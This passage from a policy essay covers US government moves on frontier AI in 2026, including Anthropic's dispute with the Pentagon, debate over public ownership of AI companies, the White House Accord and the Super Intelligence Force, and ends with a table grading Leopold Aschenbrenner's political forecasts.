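Amodei refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, which the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It accepted the "lawful purposes" wording but said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand while the case continued.

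Both supporters and opponents of a government project can cite this case. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd for a private chief executive to decide what the armed forces could do with their most powerful weapon, and Anthropic's chief executive was trying to do that. But the officials who would have run The Project were asking for fewer limits, and a company and a court resisted them. Under a single state-led project, there would have been no separate Anthropic to refuse or OpenAI to replace it.

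The dispute also showed that the government might consider using the Defense Production Act against an AI company. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse had described the act as a way to force companies into a central project. Hegseth threatened to use it for a narrower purpose but relied on other powers instead.

Congress could settle the question through legislation. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would require a person in the decision chain for any nuclear strike and write into law the Pentagon's policy of human judgement over autonomous weapons. The defence secretary could waive the autonomous weapons rule for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. The blog post *AI 161 Part 2* praises the bill as the correct way to deal with the dispute, but predicts that officials would use the waiver routinely.

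### Public ownership returns to the debate

The Pentagon dispute made nationalisation a current issue for the companies. Answering questions on X after OpenAI's agreement, Altman wrote that it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current course. The admission is striking because such a project would absorb OpenAI first. But he risked little by making it, since nobody was proposing such a project, and OpenAI has not campaigned for one.

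In June 2026 Trump took up a milder idea. Asked about public ownership of AI companies, which Senator Bernie Sanders supported, he said, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he later told TIME "I might" when asked whether the government would buy shares. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

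Trump's model was the 2025 Intel deal, in which the government acquired about 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Congress had already approved, and took no board seat. Goldman noted that Aschenbrenner's fund had reported options on about $459 million of Intel shares before the deal helped push up the price. A similar 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. Taxpayers would share the profits, and the board would continue to make the decisions. This would address the complaint that the public gains too little from AI, but not Aschenbrenner's main concerns, espionage and the chain of command. It might even weaken oversight, because the government would lose money on its shares when it delayed a model.

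The libertarian R Street Institute objected to any public ownership. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the institute in 2026, Adam Thierer argues that every major new technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That pattern is real, but it includes nuclear weapons, which few libertarians want private companies to own. From the left, Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Aschenbrenner had used the same comparison to support a government race to build AI.

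Amodei's position changed more in tone than in substance after his 2024 essay. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he finds it strange for a private company to be building this technology at all. When a CBS interviewer asked in September 2026 whether he would give it up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which would take years to arrange, but he would not commit to handing over the company.

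In 2024 Amodei wanted the entente, a coalition of democracies, to use AI against its adversaries, and by 2026 he also wanted its members to restrain AI companies and each other. In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely quotes the interview and objects that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build AGI. Neither the 2024 calls for a national project nor Amodei's proposals include that step. Altman has warned against letting a few powerful companies control AI, in remarks that TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took as a reference to Amodei.

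### Review, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Federal oversight of the models themselves grew in June 2026, when the government began reviewing new frontier models before their release. This went further than the two voluntary tests in Biden's memorandum, though companies still paid for and owned the models. However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own internal tests.

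On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and the companies themselves pay the auditors and act on their findings.

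On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence". This makes the government's statements hard to compare with the 2024 proposals, and readers who take the phrase in Bostrom's sense will badly misunderstand current policy. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declares that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win it, which Aschenbrenner could have written. But the same web page also uses the term for a schoolchildren's competition, and its claim that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards repeats almost word for word what the Action Plan said about AI in 2025.

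Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice-President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief are also members, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

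The Commission is a committee, although its name suggests an operation like The Project. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not be a research laboratory. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which sums up the Commission's reasoning. So far that reasoning has led him to coordinate agencies rather than ask for a new programme.

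The Force has taken a firmer line on accidents. When it started work in mid-October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has only existing legal powers, and no general federal law requires companies to report what their models do in testing.

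Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). He would know this model well from running the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a self-regulating body for stockbrokers. That body works because the law requires brokers to join, and the commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without mandatory membership or government oversight would depend on the companies' goodwill, as the accord does.

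The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It coordinates prosecutions, including cases against foreign states that misuse American AI, and advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The law firm Bracewell wrote in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that the task force's impact remains to be seen. Prosecutors can punish a spy who steals model weights, but usually too late to prevent the theft.

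### The record of the political forecasts

Aschenbrenner dated most of his political forecasts to 2027 or 2028, so the lack of a merger or a secure site in December 2026 does not refute him. Dubach judged the same forecasts in May 2026 and found them mostly unfulfilled or reversed, but called the verdict provisional. The direction of events is still informative, because private investors have supplied the money that Aschenbrenner expected from Congress, and the companies' security failures in the summer of 2026 led to reviews, audits and a committee.

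Leopold Aschenbrenner's most accurate political forecast was that the mood in Washington would become "somber" around 2026 or 2027. By the autumn of 2026, the director of national intelligence was in charge of AI policy, the treasury secretary was negotiating with China about AI incidents, and people in both parties were discussing public ownership. The president, however, was promising never to "stifle" the technology, and the public stakes he discussed were a way of sharing profits. Officials had begun to worry about AI, but most had not concluded that the state should build it.

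Export controls are the hardest prediction to grade. Dubach counts tighter controls among the measures Aschenbrenner expected as security concerns grew. Chinese companies can now legally buy better American chips than they could in June 2024, but they have less freedom to rent them abroad.

| Forecast | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies merge, more or less voluntarily | 2027–28 | Six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety and still compete; none has proposed a merger | Not yet due |
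| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | 2027–28 | Private companies pay for nearly all of it; the Genesis Mission began with hundreds of millions | Not yet due |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop superintelligence | 2027–28 | Pax Silica covers supply chains only and includes Gulf monarchies | Not yet due |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | The government offers land to private data centres; the researchers remain at their companies | Not yet due |
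| Export controls tighten | None given | Looser for chip sales since 2025; tighter for rented computing power since November 2026 | Partly met |
| The national security state becomes heavily involved | About 2026–27 | The intelligence director leads the Force and officials review models before release, but companies decide what to build | Partly met |
| Washington's mood becomes "somber" | About 2026–27 | Serious concern among officials and in Congress; the president rejects a slowdown | Partly met |
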